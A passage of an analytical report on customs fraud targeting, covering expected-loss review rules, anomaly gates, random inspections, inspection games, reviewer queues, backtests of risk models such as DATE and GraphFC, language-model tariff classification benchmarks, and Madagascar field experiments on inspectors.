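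However, uncertainty alone does not justify the gate, because net gain rises linearly with the probability of fraud. If half of the declarations scored at 2% have a 1% chance of fraud and the other half have a 3% chance, the average gain from reviewing them is still $246, and B should still come first. The gate is worthwhile only if scores for expensive goods tend to be too low, or if the administration learns enough from the reviews to improve later scores. Both are plausible where officers have rarely opened such goods, because the model has had few examples from which to learn what fraud in them looks like.

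The value gate also loses money when the scores are right. If the true chance of fraud in consignments like A is 0.1%, as it might be for a refinery with a long clean record, each review loses $368. An administration can check this from its own results. If officers have reviewed several hundred cases under the gate and found a fraud rate clearly below the 1.2% break-even point, the gate is too low.

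### Why unusual cases need their own gate

A risk model scores every declaration, even those unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model not to make a prediction. One is ambiguity, where similar past cases had different outcomes. For example, two tariff codes may overlap, and the declaration may lack the fact needed to choose between them, in which case more training data will not help. The other is novelty, where the case differs too much from the training data.

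A threshold on the model's score can catch ambiguous cases, because the score reflects the uncertainty, but it can easily miss novel ones. When the scooter firm first imports an oscilloscope to test its designs, the model may extend a pattern from scooter parts and return a score of 1% with no sign of uncertainty. That score is meaningless, so the expected loss calculated from it is too, even though it looks precise.

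According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a novelty filter can be separate from the model and examine each case first. Customs could therefore add one to a system it already owns. But such a filter cannot learn from the model's mistakes, so it will send reviewers some unusual cases that the model would have handled well.

Customs officers may already behave as if they had such a filter. Hillberry, Karabay and Tan argue in *Risk Management in Border Inspection*, a World Bank working paper, that inspecting agencies cannot be certain how likely a shipment is to break the rules. They found higher inspection rates for infrequent shipments, other things being equal. This uncertainty could explain the higher rates, but so could the simpler possibility that occasional importers make more mistakes.

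The most direct way to measure how unusual a case is is by its distance from past cases. If earlier controllers cost $38 on average, with a standard deviation of $6, a price of $62 is four standard deviations above the mean. A program can combine many such features and measure how far a declaration lies from its nearest neighbours in the archive. Choosing the features is difficult because there is no natural scale for comparing them. For example, a programmer has to judge whether switching from a supplier in Vietnam to one in Malaysia is a bigger change than doubling an order, and which firms look unusual depends on such choices.

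Another method is to train several models on different samples of past data and compare their answers. If they put the chance of fraud at 2%, 5% and 35%, none of the figures deserves much trust. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figures are right than disagreement is that they are unreliable, because models trained on the same inspection records share the same gaps and can all be wrong together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can give the same answer many times and still be wrong.

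Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets an administration use any measure of strangeness to limit the share of ordinary declarations it reviews. Suppose an office sets aside 999 past declarations and measures how strange each one is. A new declaration arrives, and only nine of the 999 are at least as strange. Counting the new one, it is among the strangest 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the office reviews every declaration in the strangest 1%, it will on average send no more than 1% of ordinary declarations for review. Setting this limit does not require inspection results, so selective labels do not affect it.

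The method can also replace a single suggested tariff code with a short list that contains the right code 95% of the time. Officers would then review only goods whose list has more than one code. This use does require past declarations with verified codes. In both uses, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases, and only while new trade resembles past trade. After a new tariff or a war, the office has to set aside new cases and recalibrate the method.

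Most cases that an anomaly gate stops will be innocent, since firms change suppliers and products for ordinary reasons. The review should therefore start with a light step, such as requesting the contract, before anyone inspects the goods. A later section discusses how much these gates burden firms that are trying to change what they make.

### Why some reviews must be random

Saketos and colleagues describe how selective labels can make an early mistake permanent. If early results make a program look more reliable on some type of case than it is, the system stops referring that type to people, and no further reviews correct the mistake. They propose assuming the worst about each type until enough reviews show otherwise, so that people see more cases at the start.

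Random reviews of the green channel give a direct estimate of how much fraud customs is missing. If an office clears 100,000 declarations without review, checks 500 of them at random and finds 10 frauds, it can infer that there are about 2,000 in the whole group. If officers catch only 80% of the frauds in the declarations they check, the estimate rises to about 2,500. A sample of 500 leaves a wide margin of error, but the office would have no estimate without a random sample.

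At the costs used above, those 500 checks would cost about $196,000, three-quarters of it from delays to honest traders. Where only duty is at stake, post-clearance audits would avoid most of the delay. The next section describes tests on past declarations that measured how much random checks improve later targeting.

A mathematical result also supports spreading checks more widely than the scores suggest. In *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) consider a ship with 5,000 containers, one of which holds contraband. If inspectors can line up the containers, they should open the riskiest first. If they can only pick at random, and may pick the same container twice, they should choose each container with a probability proportional to the square root of its risk, so that a container with 100 times the risk of another gets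 10 times the checks.

Suppose 50 of the containers carry half of the total risk. Opening all the containers in descending order of risk finds the contraband after about 1,280 checks on average. Square-root sampling takes about 3,000. Sampling in direct proportion to risk takes 5,000, the same as ignoring the risk scores, because inspectors keep returning to the same suspicious containers. Customs normally keeps track of which containers it has opened, so square-root sampling is not the right rule for a port. It fits better where the same traders return regularly and a clean inspection last month is little evidence about this month.

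### Traders who know the rule

The chance that a declaration is fraudulent depends partly on what traders expect customs to do, though this section has so far treated it as fixed. Game theory models this dependence with inspection games. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) lists applications of these games, including a contest between a smuggler and a customs service with one or two patrol boats.

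In a simple example, an importer saves $1,000 in duty by understating a price, but owes the duty and a $3,000 fine if caught. Cheating is profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If officers catch 80% of the frauds they review, they must review about 31% of such declarations to remove the financial incentive to cheat.

If customs reviews every declaration, importers stop cheating and the reviews are wasted, but if it then stops reviewing, they cheat again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably. Customs reviews 31% of the declarations, and importers cheat just often enough to make the reviews worth their cost, which is about 36% of the time with the review and delay costs used earlier. A heavier fine would let customs review less. It would not change how often importers cheat unless customs counts fines as income, because the cheating rate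 otherwise depends on customs' costs.

Customs does much better if it can announce a review strategy in advance and stick to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). If customs credibly promises to review slightly more than 31% of these declarations at random, importers have no reason to cheat. The promise is hard to keep, because the reviews will then find nothing and a manager under pressure to show results will want to cut them.

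The timing of reviews should also be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than days and a smuggler who can count the inspections. If the inspector has only one inspection for two days, using it on the first day leaves the second uninspected. When the penalty is as large as the smuggler's reward, the paper's formula gives a one-in-three chance of inspecting on the first day.

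A fixed threshold is the easiest review rule to exploit. Suppose customs reviews every consignment declared at $10,000 or more and none below that. An importer with goods worth $10,100 can avoid review by declaring $9,900. Now suppose the chance of review instead rises steadily from 10% at $6,000 to 90% at $14,000. The same $200 understatement reduces the chance of review by only two percentage points. If a review costs the trader $300 in delay, the understatement saves $300 under the fixed threshold but an average of only $6 when the chance rises gradually. The section on firms covers whether firms cluster below such thresholds.

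If the chance of review rises gradually with a shipment's value, an importer can still lower it by splitting the shipment. A $12,000 consignment would have a 70% chance of review, while two $6,000 consignments would have a 19% chance that officers review at least one. Customs has to add up each firm's consignments over a period before it applies any value-based review rule.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, proved a general version of the argument for decisions based on a single feature. Under fairly mild assumptions about the cost of manipulation, the most efficient rule raises the chance of a good outcome so gradually that nobody gains by altering the feature. They also warn that the institution will be tempted to return to a sharp threshold once everyone is honest, and that the law may require identical applicants to get identical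 outcomes. The legal objection is weaker for customs inspections, since world trade rules expressly allow random selection, but it would be much stronger against randomly refusing an exemption.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found that keeping a fixed rule secret can work better than choosing at random between rules, but only until the people it judges pool a small number of observations. Customs brokers are well placed to do this because they file declarations for many clients and see which ones customs stops. Random choice between rules keeps its benefit even if traders know the rules and the odds. In tests on three datasets, a random choice between two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more trees helped little.

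Traders can also make themselves expensive to check. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models a case in which half of the agents are expensive to inspect. When there are enough agents, the inspector spends the whole budget on the cheaper half and inspects none of the others. The expected-loss rule has the same weakness. If the importer behind declaration B packs a container so badly that a review costs $800 instead of $100, the review's net gain of $680 becomes a net loss of $20, and the goods go through without review. At least some of the random reviews should therefore be chosen regardless of cost.

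### When the queue is too long

All these gates send cases to the same officers. Suppose an office has four officers who each have seven hours a day for reviews, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Together they can complete 84 reviews a day. If the gates send them 120 cases a day, the backlog grows by 36 a day. After ten working days, 360 cases are waiting, which is more than four days' work.

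The longer wait changes which cases deserve review. If the delay to an honest trader now costs $1,200 instead of $300, the net gain from reviewing B drops from $680 to $140, and from reviewing C, from $230 to $140. Reviewing A now loses $636 because the trader is almost certainly honest and waits four days unnecessarily, but a value gate would still send A to the queue.

Officers can keep the queue short by spending less time on each case, but the reviews then become a formality. Suppose the gates send 420 cases a day, which leaves four minutes for each, and officers catch only 10% of frauds at that speed. Even if every case were like B, each review would lose $80, because it would still delay honest traders and would find almost no fraud. The office would lose $33,600 a day, whereas it would gain $57,120 from 84 proper reviews of the same kind of case. The catch rates are invented, but at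 some speed a review stops being worth the delay, and an office that counts only completed reviews will not notice when this happens.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem for social media platforms such as Facebook, which reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. They argue that fixed thresholds fail because the numbers of cases and reviewers vary. Their system refers a case only if the loss a review would avoid exceeds the delay it would add, which the system estimates from the number of similar cases already waiting. In simulations, this clearly outperformed rules that ignored the queue.

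Saketos and colleagues reach a similar rule for language models that can pass questions to experts. Their rule takes into account the extra waiting that each referral causes for everyone behind it. Total waiting grows faster than the queue. If experts finish one case per period, the waits in a queue of 10 add up to 55 periods, and those in a queue of 20 add up to 210. In their tests on medical questions, taking account of the queue made a difference only when experts could not keep up, and then the difference was large. Their model assumes that experts always answer correctly, so it leaves out rushed reviews, which are probably the more common response to a backlog in a customs house.

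In disputes over duty, customs can release the goods against a guarantee and review the file afterwards, which a platform cannot do. Because this does not delay the trader, reviewing A gains $540 however long the queue is, provided that the guarantee covers the duty. Officers can then reserve review before release for goods that might hurt someone and traders who might disappear.

Separate quotas for each gate would stop a surge in one from crowding out the others. If a new trade agreement brings in hundreds of unfamiliar suppliers in a month, an anomaly gate without a limit could take all 84 daily places. For cases that people review mainly to teach the system, Lykouris and Weng allow only one in the queue at a time. In a customs office, the random reviews are more likely to need protection than a limit, since they rarely find anything and a busy manager will drop them first.

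## What tests on past declarations show

The expected-loss rule works only as well as the risk scores it uses. Researchers usually test those scores on past declarations. They train a model on older declarations, have it select a fixed share of newer ones, say 5%, and look up what inspectors found in them. They then count how many of the selected declarations were false and calculate what share of all frauds and recoverable revenue the selection would have caught.

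A test on past declarations needs an inspection result for every declaration the model might choose, so it works properly only where customs inspected nearly all shipments. Few countries do that, and most of the evidence below comes from a handful that did.

### A year of Nigerian imports

In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) built and tested a model of the same name using 1.93 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017, when customs inspected nearly all imports. The model builds many small decision trees from facts such as price per kilogram, combines them with what it has learned about the importer and the tariff code, and predicts both the chance of fraud and the extra duty an inspection would bring in. The researchers trained it on the first four years and had it rank the 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were false.

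| Share inspected | Chosen declarations that were false | Share of all frauds caught | Share of extra revenue caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

These results are very good, but the last row makes the model look better than it is. Raising the share inspected from 5% to 10% would add 13,822 inspections and find only about 235 more frauds, a hit rate of 1.7%. At the costs assumed in the previous section, these extra inspections would pay for themselves only where the duty at stake is nearly $40,000 or more.

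In the same test, Kim and colleagues picked the most expensive 1% of consignments. Of these, 2.8% were false, hardly more than in a random sample, though they accounted for 15% of the extra revenue. Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that looks for declarations unlike the clean ones, caught only 22.9% of the frauds when it chose 10% of declarations. Most of the unusual imports in Nigeria were innocent, so sending unusual imports to human review would have been a poor way to find fraud there, whatever its other uses.

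Because of a technical fault, the fraudulent records contained figures that customs had corrected after inspection, while the honest ones contained the figures that traders had declared. A model could therefore have picked up traces of the correction. Kim and colleagues disclosed this and repeated the test after multiplying the values and taxes in the fraudulent records by about 0.6. The hit rate in the top 1% barely changed, and the share of revenue caught by inspecting 5% of declarations fell from 84% to about 77%. This result is only partly reassuring, because scaling the value and the tax by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them, which is one of the model's inputs. A trace would remain wherever customs had corrected a tariff code and so raised the tax but not the value.

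When the researchers inspected the top 5% within each group, the model caught 90% of the frauds by importers that were not in its training data. For tariff codes that were not in the data, it caught 73%, compared with more than 91% for common codes. These new codes also had the highest fraud rate of any group, at 3.5%.

### When most of the results are missing

A customs service that inspects 5% of imports has far less to learn from. Singh, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *GraphFC*, simulated this with data from three unnamed countries by hiding a random 95% of the inspection results in the training data. Their model, GraphFC, links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, so it can also learn from declarations that nobody inspected. The table gives the share of frauds each model caught when it selected 5% of the test declarations.

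| Country and its fraud rate | Model | Trained on all results | Trained on 5% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.2% | DATE | 21.9% | 12.9% |
| A, 1.2% | GraphFC | 22.2% | 11.8% |
| B, 4.1% | DATE | 82.9% | 11.5% |
| B, 4.1% | GraphFC | 80.1% | 40.5% |
| C, 8.2% | DATE | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| C, 8.2% | GraphFC | 31.0% | 28.2% |

The country affected the results more than the model did. Even with every result available, both models missed more than three-quarters of the frauds in country A, so an administration can't assume that a score from elsewhere will carry over to its own ports. Country B appears to be Nigeria, judging by its 165,000 importers and roughly 6,000 tariff codes. The loss of data there ruined DATE's performance and halved what GraphFC caught.

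Detection suffered most with new importers. In country B, DATE trained on 5% of the results caught 10% of the frauds in this group, and GraphFC caught 37%. The 90% in the earlier Nigerian test therefore seems to have depended on near-total inspection, which most administrations gave up long ago. GraphFC's advantage was not consistent, since it did slightly worse than DATE on new importers in country A.

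### How selective labels hide fraud

Singh and colleagues hid results at random, but customs officers open the boxes that look suspicious. A hypothetical example shows how this leads to the selective-labels problem.

1. A country receives 10,000 declarations a year, of which 500 are false. In 300 of these, an importer has understated the price of a used car. In the other 200, mobile phones enter as cheap spare parts.
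2. Officers can inspect 1,000 declarations. Used cars have always been the main problem, so they open cars and no phones.
3. The model trains on those 1,000 results. It learns a good deal about cars. It has no example of phone fraud, so it gives phones a low score.
4. The office tests the model on past inspections that it kept out of the training data. All the frauds in them involve cars, and the model catches 90%.
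5. The office adopts the model, which sends officers to 1,000 cars. They find 270 frauds. The model has caught 54% of all the fraud in the country, but every number the office can calculate still says 90%.
6. The new results go into the training data, and the next version of the model has even more evidence about cars.

More inspections of the same kind don't correct a wrong conclusion. If the office doubled its staff and assigned them all to inspect cars, it would become more confident in the same conclusion.

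The model has to score a new firm using data from similar firms, so the score may be too high or too low. If it is too high, officers inspect the firm's shipments and find nothing wrong, and the score falls after a few difficult weeks for the firm. If it is too low, officers don't inspect the shipments, so the error isn't corrected. The scooter firm's first shipments of chips could be scored too high, while a fraudster who registers a new company benefits from a score that is too low. Kim and colleagues suspected that some Nigerian importers registered new companies to escape their records.

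One way to avoid the problem is to do without inspection results. In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) analyzed 100,000 trade records with several unsupervised methods, including Isolation Forest, the algorithm that did poorly in Nigeria. The analysis flagged 1,288 shipments as high priorities for customs. As a check, Bin Ramli points to a surge of very large trades that the analysis detected in early 2021, shortly after the United States passed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, common substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. This shows that the analysis can detect a change in trade, but not how many of the 1,288 shipments were unlawful.

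Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, reports 93.75% accuracy at flagging high-risk segments of the plastics trade from United Nations trade statistics. "High-risk" seems to mean that volumes rise as prices fall. The accuracy figure can't be compared with DATE's, which counts frauds that officers found.

The alternative is to change which goods officers inspect. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, shows that when investigators always check the claims most likely to be fraudulent, the model's estimates can fail to approach the truth no matter how many claims they check. The paper proposes drawing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated chance of fraud. Suspicious claims still get most of the attention, but any claim can be selected.

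### Three countries, week by week

The best test of this idea in customs is in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used several years of data from three African countries, which they call M, N and T, that had inspected nearly everything. They simulated a customs office that repeatedly retrains its model using only the results of the inspections it chose to make.

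The simulated office starts with one month of results. Each week it receives new declarations, selects some for inspection and sees results only for those. It then retrains the model with the new results. The inspection rate starts at 100%, falls by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 10%, and stays there for years.

The researchers compared two ways of using that 10%. Under pure exploitation, the office inspects the goods DATE ranks as most suspicious. Under a hybrid strategy, DATE chooses nine-tenths of the inspections and the office uses the rest, about 1% of all imports, for exploration, which means inspecting goods to learn from them. In the simplest version, the office picks these goods at random. In the more elaborate versions, it picks goods whose inspection results would change the model most and avoids picking many similar ones. Some of these versions also favour goods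 that might yield a lot of duty.

The next table shows the revenue each strategy found, as a share of what a perfect choice of the same number of goods would have found. The figures are averages over 13 weeks.

| Strategy | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATE only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| DATE with 10% random exploration | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| DATE with the best exploration method | 61.8% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
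| Best exploration method only | 38.2% | 52.1% | 49.5% |

In countries M and N, exploration made little difference, though it did no harm. In country T, the performance of pure exploitation collapsed from time to time and never recovered for good, even as training data accumulated, while the hybrid stayed stable. Trade had changed in the meantime. For one group of clothing codes, two countries supplied most of the imports in 2015, but by 2017 a third had displaced them. An office that kept inspecting the imports it already suspected learned little about the new supplier.

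Kim and colleagues compared the items selected by each strategy in country T, where each strategy inspected 410,949 items. Those selected by pure exploitation came from only 1,392 importers. The hybrid never inspected 255,221 of these items, and 5.9% of those were false. The country's average was 8.2%, so inspecting the same number of items at random would have found more fraud. Over the whole period, the hybrid found more than twice as many frauds as pure exploitation and about three times the revenue.

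One importer's record shows how exploration can help detect later fraud. The firm had made 59 declarations since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated office had inspected none. In August 2017, the office inspected a $478 consignment that exploration happened to select and found $71 in unpaid tax. After that, DATE began to rank the firm as suspicious, and the office caught it again, including on a consignment worth $83,377. The researchers counted 1,652 importers with a similar history in the hybrid simulation, only 74 of which were inspected under pure exploitation.

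Country T also seems to be country C in the GraphFC tests, since the number of importers, the number of tariff codes and the fraud rate all match. In the GraphFC tests, hiding 95% of the results at random barely hurt DATE. In the country T test, DATE failed when it selected its own training data, although it had twice as large a share of imports to learn from. The comparison is loose because the two tests cover different periods and use different measures, but it suggests that a biased sample did more harm than a small one.

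The best share of inspections to use for exploration is much less clear. In a snapshot at week 120, it was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. On an artificial dataset covering a single year, every hybrid did slightly worse than DATE alone, perhaps because a year is too short for the learning to improve results. The Institute for Basic Science, the South Korean centre where several of the researchers worked, describes follow-up work that adjusts the share automatically, based on the model's performance and how far trade has shifted. Until an office has such a tool, 10% at random looks like a sensible default. It reduces performance only slightly where the model works and keeps the system from failing where it doesn't, and the elaborate methods added at most one percentage point.

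### What a replay leaves out

A test on past declarations assumes that officers inspect exactly what the model selects and find what earlier officers found. In practice, officers may ignore the model, or trust it so much that they stop looking carefully at anything it scores low. The records also contain old mistakes. If a hurried or bribed officer passed a false declaration in 2015, the data list it as honest, and the test counts a model's correct flag as an error.

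Traders can't react in a replay either. The importers in the Nigerian data expected an inspection every time, and some cheated anyway. If Nigeria inspected only the 5% of declarations that DATE ranks highest, some importers who had been honest because they expected a check would presumably start to cheat, and the old data can't show how they would do it. Similarly, in the simulation of country T, the $478 fraudster carries on as before after the office catches him, because his later declarations are already on file. A real fraudster might stop, which would make the inspection worth more than the simulation suggests, or register a new company, which would make it worth less.

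The tests also don't measure delay. DATE's top 5% in Nigeria would have included about 8,460 honest declarations. At the $300 per delay assumed in the previous section, delaying them would have cost $2.5 million. That is still much better for traders than inspecting everything, but a country that already inspects only 2% would see it as a new burden.

Some of these gaps close only in live use. While piloting DATE, Kim and colleagues found that changes in trade "could be fatal to the model performance". Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported a better result from two Nigerian ports, where the model supposedly detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. That figure nearly equals the 92.7% hit rate in the 2020 replay divided by the 2.24% fraud rate, so it may not be a separate finding.

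### Language models and tariff codes

Tests of tariff classification are simpler, because a product has a correct code whether or not anyone inspects it. The first six digits of a code are the same worldwide, and countries add more digits for their own rates and statistics. A program can therefore identify the general kind of product correctly but still get the duty wrong.

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 632 products from a large online shopping platform, with the messy titles and descriptions that sellers write. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tests such models on 200 American customs rulings, which are official answers to importers who asked for the right code. SmolAgents, in the table below, is software that lets a model search the web and use other tools before it answers.

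| Test and model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, October 2025: GPT-5 with SmolAgents | 82.1% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 alone | 82.1% | 70.9% | 60.0% | 41.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 82.3% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 40.5% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 78.8% | 64.1% | 45.3% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda, September 2025: ATLAS, a Llama 3.3 model trained on rulings | not reported | not reported | 57.5% | not reported | 40.0% |
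| GPT-5-Thinking | not reported | not reported | 55.5% | not reported | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking | not reported | not reported | 31.0% | not reported | 13.5% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the autumn 2025 scores probably understate what a customs office could buy now. The pattern across digits may still hold for newer models. Web search and other tools barely changed GPT-5's four-digit score but raised its ten-digit score by more than half, presumably because the last digits depend on national schedules, which are easier for a model to look up than to recall from training.

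Yang and colleagues report a score of 95.0% for human experts. The gap is large, but the comparison favours the humans somewhat because experts also wrote the answer key. Two experts classified each product separately, a senior colleague settled disagreements, and the team dropped products for which neither answer was valid. The human score therefore measures how far experts agree with each other on products they could settle, and an officer with four minutes per case would do worse.

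Both tests are also harder than classifying ordinary trade. Yang and colleagues removed products that duplicated another's category and code, which leaves fewer of the routine goods that make up much of a real queue. The ATLAS test uses rulings, which importers request when a code is in doubt. But ATLAS may be too easy in one respect, because Yuvraj and Devarakonda had another language model write each product description from the full ruling, including the correct code. The descriptions may therefore focus on the details that decide the case. Both researchers work for Flexify.AI, which runs a tariff classification tool. The test has only 200 items, so their model's two-point lead over GPT-5-Thinking at six digits amounts to four products.

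In the HSCodeComp test, most of the wrong answers from models that could use tools were real, current codes that belonged to other products. A program that only checks whether a code exists would pass them. Yang and colleagues also ran the best system up to 16 times per product and took the most common answer, but the gain was negligible. Asking a model to reconsider its work slightly lowered its score, and adding the experts' own decision rules cut the best score from 46.8% to 43.8%.

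*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a production system that assigns Chinese tariff codes in narrow steps. It settles the chapter, then the heading, then the subheading, and people can test the result of each step separately. This is useful for human review even if it adds no accuracy, because an officer who disagrees can see where the program went wrong and restart from there.

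### Whether stated confidence can decide who checks a code

An office can't work out how many codes need review from an accuracy of 46.8% alone. If the program is nearly always right on 40% of products and can identify them, officers can skip those. If it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, they have to check everything. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yuvraj and Devarakonda report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the evidence has to come from other fields, and it is mixed.

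*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) compares two models, Jev and Laya, that judge social media posts. Jev's high-confidence answers were consistently more accurate than its other answers and covered a substantial share of cases. Laya's confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right, even where its average error looked competitive on a standard measure. An office can't infer from one product's good record that another product's confidence indicates accuracy.

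A separate model can estimate confidence instead. In *Knowing What You Know* (2026), a study of business transactions, such a model was trained on logs of which predictions people had confirmed or corrected. For businesses outside its training data, its probabilities were off by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the system sent the least certain 20% of cases to reviewers. Customs offices keep similar logs. However, the model predicts whether a person will agree with a code, and that person may be wrong. If tired officers accept wrong codes for solvents, the model will learn to give those codes high probabilities. The study left out cases linked to people who had never corrected anything, which removes the worst of this problem but not all of it.

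The confidence also has to refer to the whole decision. A language model produces a code piece by piece, and a model that gives each of ten digits a 98% probability is only 82% sure of the complete code. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this point about scanned documents and adds a rule like Chow's that allows for reviewers' mistakes. If *q* is the probability that an output is right, *r* the chance that it is still wrong after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error, review is worthwhile when

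*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* ÷ *L*

For the scooter firm's controllers, the threshold is 87.5% if officers never err, as in the previous section. It falls to 82.5% if officers are wrong 5% of the time, about as often as the experts in the HSCodeComp test, and to 67.5% if they are wrong 20% of the time.

An office can test a program's confidence scores before relying on them. Suppose the program classifies 1,000 past declarations whose codes a laboratory or a specialist has verified, and it assigns more than 90% confidence to 500 of its codes. If 480 of those 500 are right, the scores are consistent with the program's accuracy. If only 400 are right, the program is overconfident, and the office should raise the threshold or ignore the scores. The 500 cases would average about five for each of the tariff's 97 main chapters, too few to judge any one chapter, so the office would need larger samples for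 the chapters where errors matter most. It should also draw the declarations at random, because using codes that officers verified for looking doubtful would introduce the selective-labels problem into the test.

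## What experiments on reviewers show

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that officers catch 80% of the frauds they review and act on what they find. But an officer can miss a false price, or notice it and take a bribe to let it pass. More information may help officers spot false prices but will do little to stop bribery. The most direct evidence on both problems comes from Madagascar, where researchers studied what inspectors did when they learned more about particular declarations.

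### Outside advice on prices in Madagascar

Customs collected nearly half of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, and about two-thirds of the fraud it records is undervaluation. GasyNet, a public-private partnership, gives each import declaration a risk score. For about 6% of declarations, its specialists abroad also write valuation advice, a detailed report on what each item should have cost. The inspector reads this advice before deciding the value and the tax, but doesn't have to follow it. Although people write the advice, it reaches the inspector at the same point as a model's price estimate would.

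Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, estimated the effect of this advice between January 2016 and October 2018. Because GasyNet writes advice for the riskiest declarations, they could not simply compare declarations with and without it. They instead compared ports and months in which GasyNet wrote advice for different shares of declarations with the same risk score. If that share changes for reasons unrelated to the goods, the accompanying change in fraud findings measures the advice's effect.

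They then ran a randomised trial at eight seaports from October 2018 to February 2019, using only high-risk declarations. The customs service's risk unit wrote detailed comments on a random selection of these, ideally including a likely price, references to earlier shipments and instructions on what to check. Another random selection carried a message telling the inspector that someone would later evaluate how they handled that declaration.

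The table gives the effects. The two right-hand columns cover declarations that had no valuation advice.

| Outcome | Valuation advice | Detailed comments | Monitoring message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the red channel | No clear effect | +11.7 points | No clear effect |
| Goods scanned | +13.2 points | +10.6 points | Increase |
| Fraud recorded | +21.7 points | +3.1 points | No clear effect |
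| Tax collected | +5.2% | +1.0% | No clear effect |
| Time to clear | More than doubled | +27% | No clear effect |

Chalendard and colleagues also give a lower figure, 10.3 points, for the effect of valuation advice on scanning. Without advice or comments, inspectors recorded fraud in only 3.2% of declarations, so the comments roughly doubled the number of frauds reported.

Only comments that named a price or a weight, or cited an earlier shipment, raised fraud findings and revenue. Vaguer comments caused about as much extra scanning and delay, with no clear gain. The analysts chose when to be specific, so this comparison was not random, but the researchers got similar results when they used differences between the unit's three teams. A message containing only "high risk of undervaluation" therefore seems a poor way to start a review, because it delays the trader and gives the officer none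 of the evidence that valuation law requires for rejecting a declared price.

Valuation advice costs about $250 per declaration, and Chalendard and colleagues estimate that it brings in $441 more tax. They based that gain on the average declaration, though GasyNet gives advice on declarations with more tax at stake. They also left out the cost of delay to traders. If that cost averages more than $191 per declaration, the advice loses money for the country as a whole, assuming a dollar of delay counts as much as a dollar of tax.

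The monitoring message had a narrower effect. Inspectors scanned more goods, which an auditor can easily verify, but they did not find more fraud. The message did not threaten any penalty, and only 6% of inspectors believed that the service punished unethical behaviour. Strikes had just ended and a presidential election was under way, so inspectors may have expected their managers to leave. The customs director had also warned all inspectors that monitoring would intensify, so the trial measured only what a message on one declaration adds to a general warning. The trial could easily have missed a modest effect because the main comparison included only 196 declarations with the message.

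### Less effect where more tax was at stake

Chalendard and colleagues called a declaration high-stakes if the tax due at the advised price exceeded $10,000. When importers had declared half of the advised value, accepting the advice would have meant doubling the declared value, but inspectors raised it by about 10% on high-stakes declarations and 22% on others. Inspectors also recorded fraud less often on heavily undervalued high-stakes declarations and cleared them faster.

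Corruption is an obvious explanation. An inspector earns about $11,000 a year and oversees the collection of roughly $10 million, so a large importer can offer far more than the inspector's salary. Fear may matter too, since 31% of inspectors said traders regularly threatened them.

Quantity discounts could also explain the smaller adjustments without misconduct. Firms that buy in bulk pay less per unit, so the advised price may be too high for large consignments, and an honest inspector would be right to adjust less. The researchers compared declarations from the same importer and the same inspector, which rules out some differences between large and small firms but not quantity discounts. The faster clearance counts against this explanation, because an honest dispute over a large invoice should take longer.

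The randomised trial only weakly supports the central finding. Inspectors again raised taxes less on high-stakes declarations, but the difference in recorded fraud was not statistically significant, and none of these results was significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The finding therefore rests mainly on a non-random comparison, in a country where only 23% of inspectors thought their colleagues acted with integrity. This is good reason to check whether the same pattern exists elsewhere before assuming that it does.

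Even if the pattern is general, officers may still do better to review large consignments. Suppose two importers each declare half the true value of their goods, one declaring $10,000 and the other $50,000, and the tax rate is 30%. Raising the small declaration by 22% brings in $660, while raising the large one by 10% brings in $1,500. But an administration that expected a 22% adjustment on both would have expected $3,300 from the large one. In the expected-loss rule, the share of fraud that review corrects, *d*, can fall as the sum at stake rises.

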